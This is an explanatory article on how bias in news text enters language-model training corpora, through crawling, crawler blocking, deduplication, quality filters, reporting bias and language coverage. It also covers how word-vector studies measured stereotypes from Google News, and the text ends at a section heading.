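# Bias in the news text used to train language models, and its effect on what the models conclude

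## How news reaches a language model and where bias can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. News articles are a modest part of that collection, but they and their copies on other sites make up much of what a model can learn from about elections, wars, companies and crime. A slant or gap in the reporting can therefore appear in the model's answers.

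Bias here means any consistent gap between news text and the world it describes. A newspaper can add to this gap even if every sentence it prints is accurate, because the gap also depends on which events editors choose to cover and how often other sites reprint the stories.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much web text is news by using a classifier to sort pages by format. Articles by journalists on current events made up 9.0% of the 200 billion tokens of cleaned text they sorted (a token is a word or part of a word). Press releases and other announcements by organisations made up another 3.4%. Editorials and long reads were grouped with essays, obituaries and memoirs in a category that made up 6.6%, so journalism's total share is somewhere above 9%.

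### The route of one article

News can enter a training corpus through copies on other sites as well as from the site that first published it. When a local newspaper reports a court verdict, for example, an aggregator may take the whole text, a blogger may paste three paragraphs, and someone may post it to a forum. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a Chinese-language training corpus for documents that share long runs of words with state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which suggests that a count of news sites understates how much news wording a corpus holds.

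Next, a crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, has to find the page. Open training corpora typically start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected this way. Some publishers block crawlers from their sites, but those blocks don't cover copies of their articles posted elsewhere, such as on a forum.

The next steps are easiest to see in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published its whole procedure. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed spam, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and everything not in English, including news reports, however good they were. This left 38.8 billion documents.

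The next step removed duplicates in three rounds. The first compared documents by a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. The second looked for near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, and kept only the most recent document in each cluster, which removed 23% of the remaining documents. The last cut long passages that recurred across otherwise different documents. This left 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of those that had passed the filters.

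Developers remove duplicates because they waste training time and encourage memorisation, the ability to complete a passage word for word. This remains standard practice. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on models small enough to run on a user's own device, describes the same step and reports that most of the duplicates were between public corpora all derived from Common Crawl. The Olmo procedure matches wording, so if twenty reporters each write up the verdict in their own words, all twenty articles stay. The MobileLLM-R2 procedure also compares numerical summaries of meaning and can catch close paraphrases, though two full accounts of one trial may well differ enough for both to stay.

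Repetition also comes back by another door. Having cleaned the pool, the Olmo developers sorted it into 24 topics, with 20 tiers of quality in each, and chose how much of every tier to use. One of their example settings drops the bottom 40% and uses the top 5% seven times over. The quality score comes from a classifier that learned to recognise text resembling chatbot dialogues and plain-language explanations; nothing in it checks whether a report is true. (Such filters can change the amount of news a good deal. One that Wettig and colleagues examined cut news articles from 9.0% of the text to 3.9%.)

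The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce prediction errors. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse replies.

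Post-training may not remove a lean that a model picked up from earlier text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, already had political leanings as a base model and still had them after the later training stages. This result is for one open model, and a developer who set out to change a lean in post-training might well succeed.

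A news article can also reach an answer without being used in training, through retrieval, in which the system looks up pages when someone asks a question and answers from them. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that forecasts events from the news this way. The model writes search queries, a search program returns the best-matching articles, and the model rates their relevance and discards those that score low. It then summarises the rest and produces a probability. A chatbot with web search works similarly, and also draws on what it learned in training.

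### Why a model's expectations follow the text

During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text, call it *c*, and gives every possible next token *x* a probability *q*. It then incurs a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over the whole corpus, the penalty is smallest when

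*q*(*x* | *c*) = *n*(*c*, *x*) / *n*(*c*)

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of times the stretch of text *c* occurs in the corpus, and *n*(*c*, *x*) is the number of times *x* follows it. Both counts reflect events only through what people wrote about them. If people wrote about one outcome far more often than it happened, the best-scoring model gives that outcome far too high a probability.

In a made-up example, a court decides 1,000 cases, 500 with one outcome and 500 with the other. Reporters find the first outcome more interesting, so the press covers 80 of those cases and only 20 of the others. Each of the 80 reports then spreads until it appears five times on the web, while each of the other 20 appears once.

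| | First outcome | Second outcome | Share of first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in court | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Reports in the press | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Texts on the web, with copies | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| Texts after removal of duplicates | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A model that fits the raw corpus gives the first outcome a probability of 95%. Its average penalty per text, using natural logarithms, is 0.19, compared with 0.69 if it gave the true figure of 50%. Training lowers this penalty, so it moves the model away from the correct answer.

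Removing duplicates lowers the figure only to 80%, because it corrects for repeated stories but not for which cases the press chose to report. Getting from 80% to 50% requires knowing that the press reported 16% of the cases with the first outcome and 4% of the cases with the second. Dividing 80 by 0.16 and 20 by 0.04 then gives 500 for each outcome. Those two rates can't be worked out from the articles. They come from the court's own register, which may not be in any training corpus.

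The formula is an idealisation, because real models do not keep a table of counts. They are trained on most sentences only once and generalise from similar ones. A model that has also learned from the court's annual statistics may answer "about half" when asked for the share, yet still lean towards the first outcome when it continues a story about a trial. Experiments are needed to show which influence is stronger, and some have found that frequency affects models' answers. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to be right when the correct answer matched frequency patterns in text, and were more likely to make errors when the pattern was weak or favoured the wrong answer.

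"Reasoning" here means the judgements a model reaches from what it has learned, whether or not it writes out its steps. In the court example, this includes sorting a new case file by likely outcome, estimating how many cases end the first way, forecasting next week's verdict, and answering an open question such as whether the court is harsh. The same skewed rate can affect all of these. Working through the steps carefully does not help much if the starting rate is wrong and nothing in the question reveals the error.

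### Five kinds of bias in a news corpus

News text can mislead a language model through the outlets in the corpus, the events they cover, the way they frame those events, the number of times a story recurs, and what is missing. Distinguishing these problems is useful because fixing one often does not fix the others.

Which news outlets end up in a training corpus depends on which sites the crawler can access, on language and on filters. Even a corpus with thousands of newspapers can lack those of a particular region or political camp.

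The choice of which events to cover is a separate source of bias. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their mentions in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so a developer who balanced a liberal paper with a conservative one would leave this distortion largely unchanged. Coverage also depends on where an event happens, not only on how dramatic it is. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) linked articles to disasters and terrorist attacks across 128 countries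 and estimated how coverage varies with the characteristics of the country.

Two outlets can cover the same event and still frame it differently. On climate, Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning texts in training corpora stress economic stability and national sovereignty, while left-leaning ones stress urgency and scientific authority. Texts of either kind can be factually correct throughout. Differences in framing often accompany differences in which events are covered. UC Davis, in *Research Suggests Nationwide Racial Bias in Media Reporting on Gun Violence*, describes an analysis of nearly 36,000 stories on individual shootings, which found that both the amount of coverage and the language differed with the racial and ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. Balancing the number of stories would leave the differences in language in place.

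Repetition in the training text amplifies any bias that the earlier choices let through. It is also the one distortion that developers can largely undo without knowing which claims are true, because they can find identical texts without checking facts. However, the Olmo developers note that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and that removing the duplicates discards this information.

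Bias from missing coverage is the hardest to see, because missing reports can't be counted or reweighted. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with an expert index. Every model rated most countries as less free than the experts did, and the shortfall was largest in the freest countries. They suggest that journalists in free countries document violations at length, while censorship prevents such reports in repressive countries, so fewer of those countries' violations appear in the training text. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one index. The evidence from war reporting is also correlational. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models' forecasts of conflicts vary with the media attention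 each conflict gets.

### Reporting bias, from word counts to neural models

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" to mean that how often people write about things differs from how often those things happen. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times in connection with people, while "breathed" appeared only 725,000 times. Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes per mile travelled in the United States, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The phrase "won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

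Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that writers leave out what the reader already knows and include what the reader will find interesting. News takes both habits to an extreme. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily headline about those deaths would never change. Gordon and Van Durme added that the bias differs between kinds of publication, and even between newspapers. They also retold a story about Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense by hand for a computer, which once concluded that everyone born before 1900 had been famous because its database included only famous people from that era.

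They also had a partial remedy, which was to count each distinct reference only once. An earlier evaluation of 480 machine-extracted statements supports this. Statements that the software had found at least twice were better than those it had found once, but finding a statement more than twice made almost no further difference.

All this concerned software that extracted facts directly from sentences. Neural language models generalise, so they might learn that people breathe even if no one has written it down. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are now of historical interest. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ..." and compared the scores with statistics on how often Americans do or experience various things over a lifetime. The models came closer to the statistics than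 raw word counts did for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but they did worse overall, mostly because they exaggerated rare events. On a measure of distance where zero is a perfect match, word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

Shwartz and Choi's experiment clearly shows that the models exaggerated the rare and newsworthy, but not how much of the exaggeration was already in their training text. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias of their training corpus, but the word counts came from a Google collection, not the three models' training text. They themselves suspect that BERT overestimated the frequency of dying because Wikipedia has so many entries on dead people. A model's score for a word is also only a stand-in for a frequency.

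Larger models and more training data do not seem to have solved the problem on their own. The most direct recent evidence comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that just 0.1% of the captions in one very large collection express a spatial relation such as "left of", because people who caption a photograph seldom bother to mention it. Open models did poorly on questions about such relations, and neither more data, nor larger models, nor captions from more languages produced the skill by default. Annotators who were explicitly asked for the missing information wrote two to three times as many captions with counts and spatial relations, and models trained on deliberately collected material improved. Captions are not news, but the same reasoning applies to both, since a larger sample of what the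 same kind of writers choose to mention has the same things missing.

### Why bias from training is harder to trace and remove

Suppose a chatbot gives the first outcome in the court example a 95% probability. If it based that figure on retrieved pages, someone can open them, notice that most are copies, and exclude them, which can change the next answer at once. When Lu and Zhang limited a forecasting system to the 2,000 most frequent publishers in its archive, articles from obscure sites stopped affecting its forecasts without any retraining.

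If the figure came from pretraining, there is no source page to check. Each training document changed a great many weights by a tiny amount, and the weights don't record which documents changed them. Waight and colleagues describe this as cutting information off from its source. They also point to research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of specific training material without damaging the model. Outsiders do not know the exact contents of the corpus for widely used commercial models, so they cannot draw up a table like the one above and have to rely on inference. They can switch off web search and ask again, or check whether the model completes a passage word for word. With an open model, they can also try continued pretraining, which means training it on added documents, and see what changes.

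Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it looks, because two chatbots that both answer 95% may have learned that figure from the same 80 stories. MobileLLM-R2 alone draws on three large collections derived from Common Crawl, and Ceron and colleagues found much the same political make-up in the pretraining data of different model families.

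## Which news sites end up in training data

The major crawlers that gather text for language models generally check a site's robots.txt file before they collect its pages. In this file, the site's owner lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The owner can shut out a crawler with two lines, one that names it and one that puts the whole site off limits. The format dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary.

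Some owners therefore also use active blocking, in which the server refuses to send the page. Each page request includes the name of the program making it, and the server can refuse any request that gives a name on its blocklist. A crawler that gives a false name can still get through.

A site owner can treat training and retrieval differently because AI companies use separate crawlers for them. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) distinguish crawlers that collect text for training, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, from those that fetch pages when a user asks a question, such as ChatGPT-User. Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), owners can list Google-Extended in robots.txt to control whether Google may use their pages to train its Gemini models and support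 the models' answers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt files. The AI search company Perplexity, however, drew press coverage in June 2024 because its crawler had ignored them. The next month, 26 reputable news sites that had given it partial access blocked it completely.

### Reputable sites block far more often than misinformation sites

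That last count comes from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), which compared reputable sites with misinformation sites. It grouped them using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates mostly English-language outlets by hand. The 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and at most a moderate political lean. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings and a label of questionable, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific. The researchers used servers in seven parts of the world to fetch each site's robots.txt file, then searched it for the names of 63 AI-related crawlers.

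Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Among all working sites, with or without a file, the figures were about 58% and 7%. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named 0.77. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a valid file, and under the protocol a crawler may treat a missing file as permission.

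They tracked this over time using Internet Archive copies of the files from six dates, four months apart. The share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The table gives the shares for the two crawlers that matter most here.

| Snapshot | Reputable sites, GPTBot | Reputable sites, CCBot | Misinformation sites, GPTBot | Misinformation sites, CCBot |
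|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Blocking of GPTBot levelled off by the spring of 2024, but blocking of CCBot kept rising. The rise in CCBot blocking probably affects more models, since many developers start from Common Crawl.

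The figures for active blocking are rather different. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under a neutral name, then under two names associated with Anthropic (ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI), and then under the neutral name again to discard sites whose response had changed for some other reason. Nearly equal shares of reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) returned no page to ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%, and 16.9% and 9.8% refused both names. Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused both names also banned both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both.

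So the robots.txt files make misinformation sites look more open to Anthropic's crawlers than they are. The test doesn't show how the same sites treat GPTBot or CCBot.

The comparison also can't show that sites block crawlers because they are accurate. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues concluded that popularity alone could not explain the gap, but they left organisation size and business model for later work. Business model could matter because newspapers that sell subscriptions or hope to license their articles have a reason to block crawlers, while sites that exist to spread a message have a reason to let them in. Some propaganda networks appear to design their pages for crawlers.

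### Whether the blocks have made corpora less reliable

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues raise the possibility that models now learn less from good journalism and more from misinformation, but they did not examine any training corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first confirmed the pattern in a sample of 3,668 news outlets, where 55.4% of those with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. The ratings again came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two studies would share any errors in them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then examined FineWeb, a cleaned English-language training corpus made from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

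That large relative drop is consistent with this explanation, but other causes could also have produced it. The mix of news in Common Crawl was already shifting before anyone blocked AI crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts pages from state media in FineWeb and classifies the outlets as independent or government-controlled. State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the pages in each crawl from 2013 to 2020. Government-controlled outlets accounted for 39% and 27% of those state media pages in the two crawls of 2013, and for about two thirds in the crawls of 2020, three years before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

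In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed the whole of CC-News, a separate archive of news articles that Common Crawl has collected since August 2016. The archive took in a record 18.1 million articles in November 2022, and its monthly volume fell from 2023 onwards. They suggest that publishers' new rules against CCBot may be the reason, but they did not test this.

Several things work against any decline, including the continued use of old crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier picked out as educational. They found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had barred Common Crawl from accessing by August 2025. That text is still in the corpus. But a page saved in 2022 has nothing about events in 2025, so blocking should reduce recent news first and leave the older record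 mostly intact.

When a site blocks crawlers, they can also collect its articles from copies on other sites, as the previous section described. Developers can remove known misinformation sites by name, even if those sites' robots.txt files allow crawling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release for educational quality and found no general decline. The share of text that passed the threshold averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since. This is only mildly reassuring about news, because educational quality is not the same as accuracy.

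Other evidence suggests that sites restrict more of their text than their robots.txt files indicate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of C4, an older corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. Robots.txt files restricted 5% of C4, while the sites' terms of service restricted 45%. A developer who honoured those terms would lose far more text than one who followed only the robots.txt files.

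One widely used open corpus seems to have lost some of its most reliable news, and blocking is a plausible cause. Neither study shows that misinformation has replaced that news in the corpora of commercial models, or that any model's answers got worse.

Blocking affects retrieval more directly, because a system that needs to open a page now can't rely on an archive of old pages. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file also blocked ChatGPT-User. A chatbot that obeys these files can't read those sites when it looks something up, although it may still find their reporting elsewhere.

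### Licences and the dispute over paywalled articles

Some publishers allow crawlers from an AI company that pays them and block the others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publications including *The Times*, *Bild*, *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal* allowed OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly barring others. A licence can also cover paywalled text, which crawlers should not be able to reach. In 2024 the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that the *Financial Times* had agreed to give OpenAI articles from both sides of its paywall for training.

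Such deals have multiplied, and Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of them, *News generative AI deals revealed*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. As of early November 2026, CNN and the British newspaper group Reach were the latest publishers to sign with Google. Meta had agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, up to $50 million a year. OpenAI had signed India's two largest newspaper groups, in deals reportedly worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

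Licences put good reporting back into the corpora of companies that pay for it, but not into public corpora such as FineWeb. The Reuters Institute notes that the publishers who strike individual deals are often large, though others have begun to bargain together. A small newspaper that blocks crawlers and has no licence may drop out of future training data.

Many publishers have gone to court instead, and some have done both. According to Tobitt's list, more than 30 US local newspaper companies, which together own about 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. *The New York Times* and a group of regional papers have sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that they accuse Brave of scraping news articles and selling them to AI developers as training data. If that is true, a publisher's articles could end up in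 training data even if it blocked every AI company's crawler.

The dispute over Common Crawl is about articles it has already collected. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation that found millions of paywalled articles in the archive, according to a summary by the trade site PPC Land. Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the crawler never logs in to a site or goes behind a paywall. Both accounts could be accurate, because some sites send the full article to every visitor and then hide it with code that runs in the browser. A crawler that doesn't run the code receives the whole text.

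Skrenta also explained that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files without breaking them, so it leaves an unwanted site out of later crawls and hides the old pages from its search tools. The text stays in the files, and publishers have objected. The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) reports that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a formal demand in June that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had. Skrenta declined to comment on the demand.

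Future crawls will change more than past ones. Common Crawl publishes a register of owners who have opted out, and by June it listed more than 900 news sites under the Alliance's entry alone. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) names CNN, NBC and USA Today among the 20 publishers behind the April letter, but the list attached to the letter also includes hundreds of local papers, such as the *Leavenworth Times* in Kansas. Other sites will usually have their own version of a national story, but a local paper's report on a county court case may be the only one.

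### How a quality filter chooses among the pages

A page that gets past all this must still pass the developer's filters. One common type is a classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer has already approved. The best-documented example is an older one that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of that model's training mix, a figure repeated in Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description.

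They began with two piles of text. The approved pile had 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The other pile had 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. They then trained a classifier to tell the piles apart from the words and short phrases on each page. For a new page it gives

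*P*(high quality) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is how often a word or phrase occurs on the page, each *w* is a weight set during training, and *b* is a constant. Phrases typical of the approved pile have positive weights, and phrases typical of the random pile have negative weights. The developer can then discard pages with low scores or include them less often. Gururangan and colleagues' version assigned 91.7% of the test text to the right pile.

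A false report in the style of a news agency will score well under this formula, because the formula measures only wording. The choice of approved text therefore matters a great deal. In OpenWebText, the BBC and the *Guardian* each supplied 1.5% of the documents, followed by the *Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and Reuters. Only 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. In effect, the classifier learned its standard of quality partly from large British and American newsrooms.

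Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing this standard favours by applying the filter to 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School papers suit this question because each one can be matched to census figures for its area. Papers from larger schools, and from richer, better educated and more urban areas, were more likely to score highly.

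Subject and style also affected the scores. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. These features explained about a third of the variation in scores. In a separate comparison, the scores did not correspond to ratings of news sources' factual accuracy.

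The schools were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template, and teachers may have edited some of the articles. Gururangan and colleagues showed whose articles a filter would remove, but they did not train a language model on the filtered text to see what it would get wrong. Newer filters use different examples. The Olmo 3 filter described earlier also selects text by its resemblance to examples, but it may not favor election coverage as GPT-3's filter did.

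Early audits of C4, now historical, found problems with its filtering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a 2021 audit by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which showed that the filters had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis that found the corpus still contained material tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories.

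### Countries and languages with little news

Lazzaroni and colleagues made the most complete recent count of where the news in an open archive comes from. Their version of CC-News has 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, or about 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Country of the outlet | Articles (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 301.3 | 22.2% |
| Germany | 74.7 | 5.5% |
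| Italy | 60.5 | 4.5% |
| France | 55.6 | 4.1% |
| India | 52.2 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 49.7 | 3.7% |
| Russia | 48.1 | 3.5% |
| Country unknown | 225.5 | 16.6% |

Italy has more articles than India, which has more than twenty times as many people. No African country is among the fifteen with the most articles. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the country is unknown for a sixth of the archive. Japan, for example, is missing from the top fifteen even though the archive has 18.2 million articles in Japanese, more than the total for Canada, which is on the list.

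The imbalance between languages is even greater. English accounts for 507 million articles, or 37%, and Spanish for 135 million. Greek has almost as many articles (18.5 million) as Hindi (20.1 million). Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria, has about 41,500 articles from the whole decade, or one in every 33,000. That count is uncertain, because a second program for identifying languages found only 26,000.

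Part of the cause is how the archive finds articles. Its crawler follows news feeds and sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of a site's pages, so it is likely to miss outlets that don't maintain them. Lazzaroni and colleagues also kept duplicates, so a news agency report that a hundred papers reprinted counts a hundred times. These figures are for an archive, which a developer may filter heavily before training. For example, the English-only rule in the Olmo procedure would remove every article in Yoruba.

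Choosing a different news archive can replace most of the outlets a model learns from. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) compared six months of CC-News with GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world. Each had roughly 100 million articles, but only 5.4% of the news sources appeared in both. CC-News also contained material that wasn't news, including close to 20,000 "articles" from Reddit and some from pornography sites.

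In the smallest languages, a single broadcaster may supply most of the news text. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a corpus of web text in Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three minority languages of Vietnam. Two websites of the state radio service supplied over 81% of it, and one regional newspaper another 15%. A model that learned about current events from this corpus would get mostly the government's account, and adding more pages from the same sites would not change that.

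A language model with web search can reach local outlets that its training data lacks. However, *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that when language models looked up events in the region, they used less local and less varied news than ordinary search engines did. The comparison is imperfect for OpenAI's GPT, because the researchers could see only the pages it cited, not all the pages it retrieved. The local articles were evidently available, so a better search tool could correct this shortfall without any change to the model's training.

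## Stereotypes learned from Google News and The New York Times

News from established newsrooms carries stereotypes too. Researchers first measured this in the 2010s using word vectors, an older technique in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers. Word vectors are far simpler than today's language models and take little computing power to train, so researchers can retrain them many times with different articles left out. This still provides some of the clearest evidence of what a program learns from particular articles.

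### Word vectors and the Google News analogies

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually between 100 and 500, that represents a word. The training program uses which words appear near each other to adjust the numbers until words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. The vector for "France", for example, ends up close to those for "Austria" and "Italy". The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

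In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular public set of word vectors trained on Google News articles. The vectors completed "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen", but they also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker" and "father is to doctor as mother is to ..." with "nurse". The researchers remarked that one might have hoped for little gender bias, since professional journalists wrote much of the text.

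The method returns the best available word for any puzzle, however poor the fit, so one striking answer doesn't prove much. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also had a program look for pairs of words *x* and *y* that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. It scored each pair by

cos(she − he, *x* − *y*)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Pairs with very different meanings scored zero. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half of them saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and at least half found 72 pairs appropriate, including queen–king.

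Word counts alone would have missed some of this bias. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual (the reporting bias described earlier). The vector for "nurse" was still closer to "female", because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears. Similar bias also appeared in vectors trained on a general crawl of the web, which ranked occupations from most female to most male much as the news vectors did (rank correlation 0.81).

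### Do the vectors just reflect who does which job?

Most nurses are women, so a program that links "nurse" with "she" may have learned a fact about the job market rather than reporters' prejudice. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the same Google News vectors with US occupation figures. It measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to words for women than to words for men. The share of women in the occupation in 2015 accounted for 46% of the variation in this measure. Occupations split evenly between men and women had no measurable lean toward either set of words.

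That is good support for the objection, but Garg and colleagues also had crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with one gender. Among the occupations with ratings, the ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in the vectors' lean, and the real shares alone explained 41%. In a regression that included both, the ratings still predicted the lean, while the real shares no longer added anything significant. So the vectors seem to match what people think of as women's work more closely than they match who does the work.

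The regression can't completely separate people's stereotypes from the real shares, because the stereotypes partly follow those shares. The Google News articles also came from a span of years, not just 2015. A correlation of this kind can't show which articles, if any, produced the lean.

### How the association test works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced what became the standard score for such bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people don't report. WEAT needs four lists of words. In the version that matters here, these are science words, arts words, male words such as "he" and "brother", and female words such as "she" and "sister". For each science or arts word *c*, the test computes

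*g*(*c*) = average cos(*c*, male words) − average cos(*c*, female words)

A positive *g* means that the word is closer to the male words. The overall score is

*d* = (average *g* of science words − average *g* of arts words) / standard deviation of *g* over all science and arts words

Here is an example with invented similarities and only two words in each of the first two lists:

| Word | Average similarity to male words | Average similarity to female words | *g* |
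|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| dance | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The science words average 0.08 and the arts words −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.084, so *d* is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67. A *d* of zero would mean the two lists have the same average, and when the lists are of equal length, *d* always lies between −2 and 2.

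A high score doesn't necessarily mean a large difference, because the test divides the difference by the standard deviation. If every value of *g* in the table were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.67. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The formula also doesn't include how many scientists are women, so the score alone can't distinguish slanted reporting from a real imbalance.

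### Removing articles and training again

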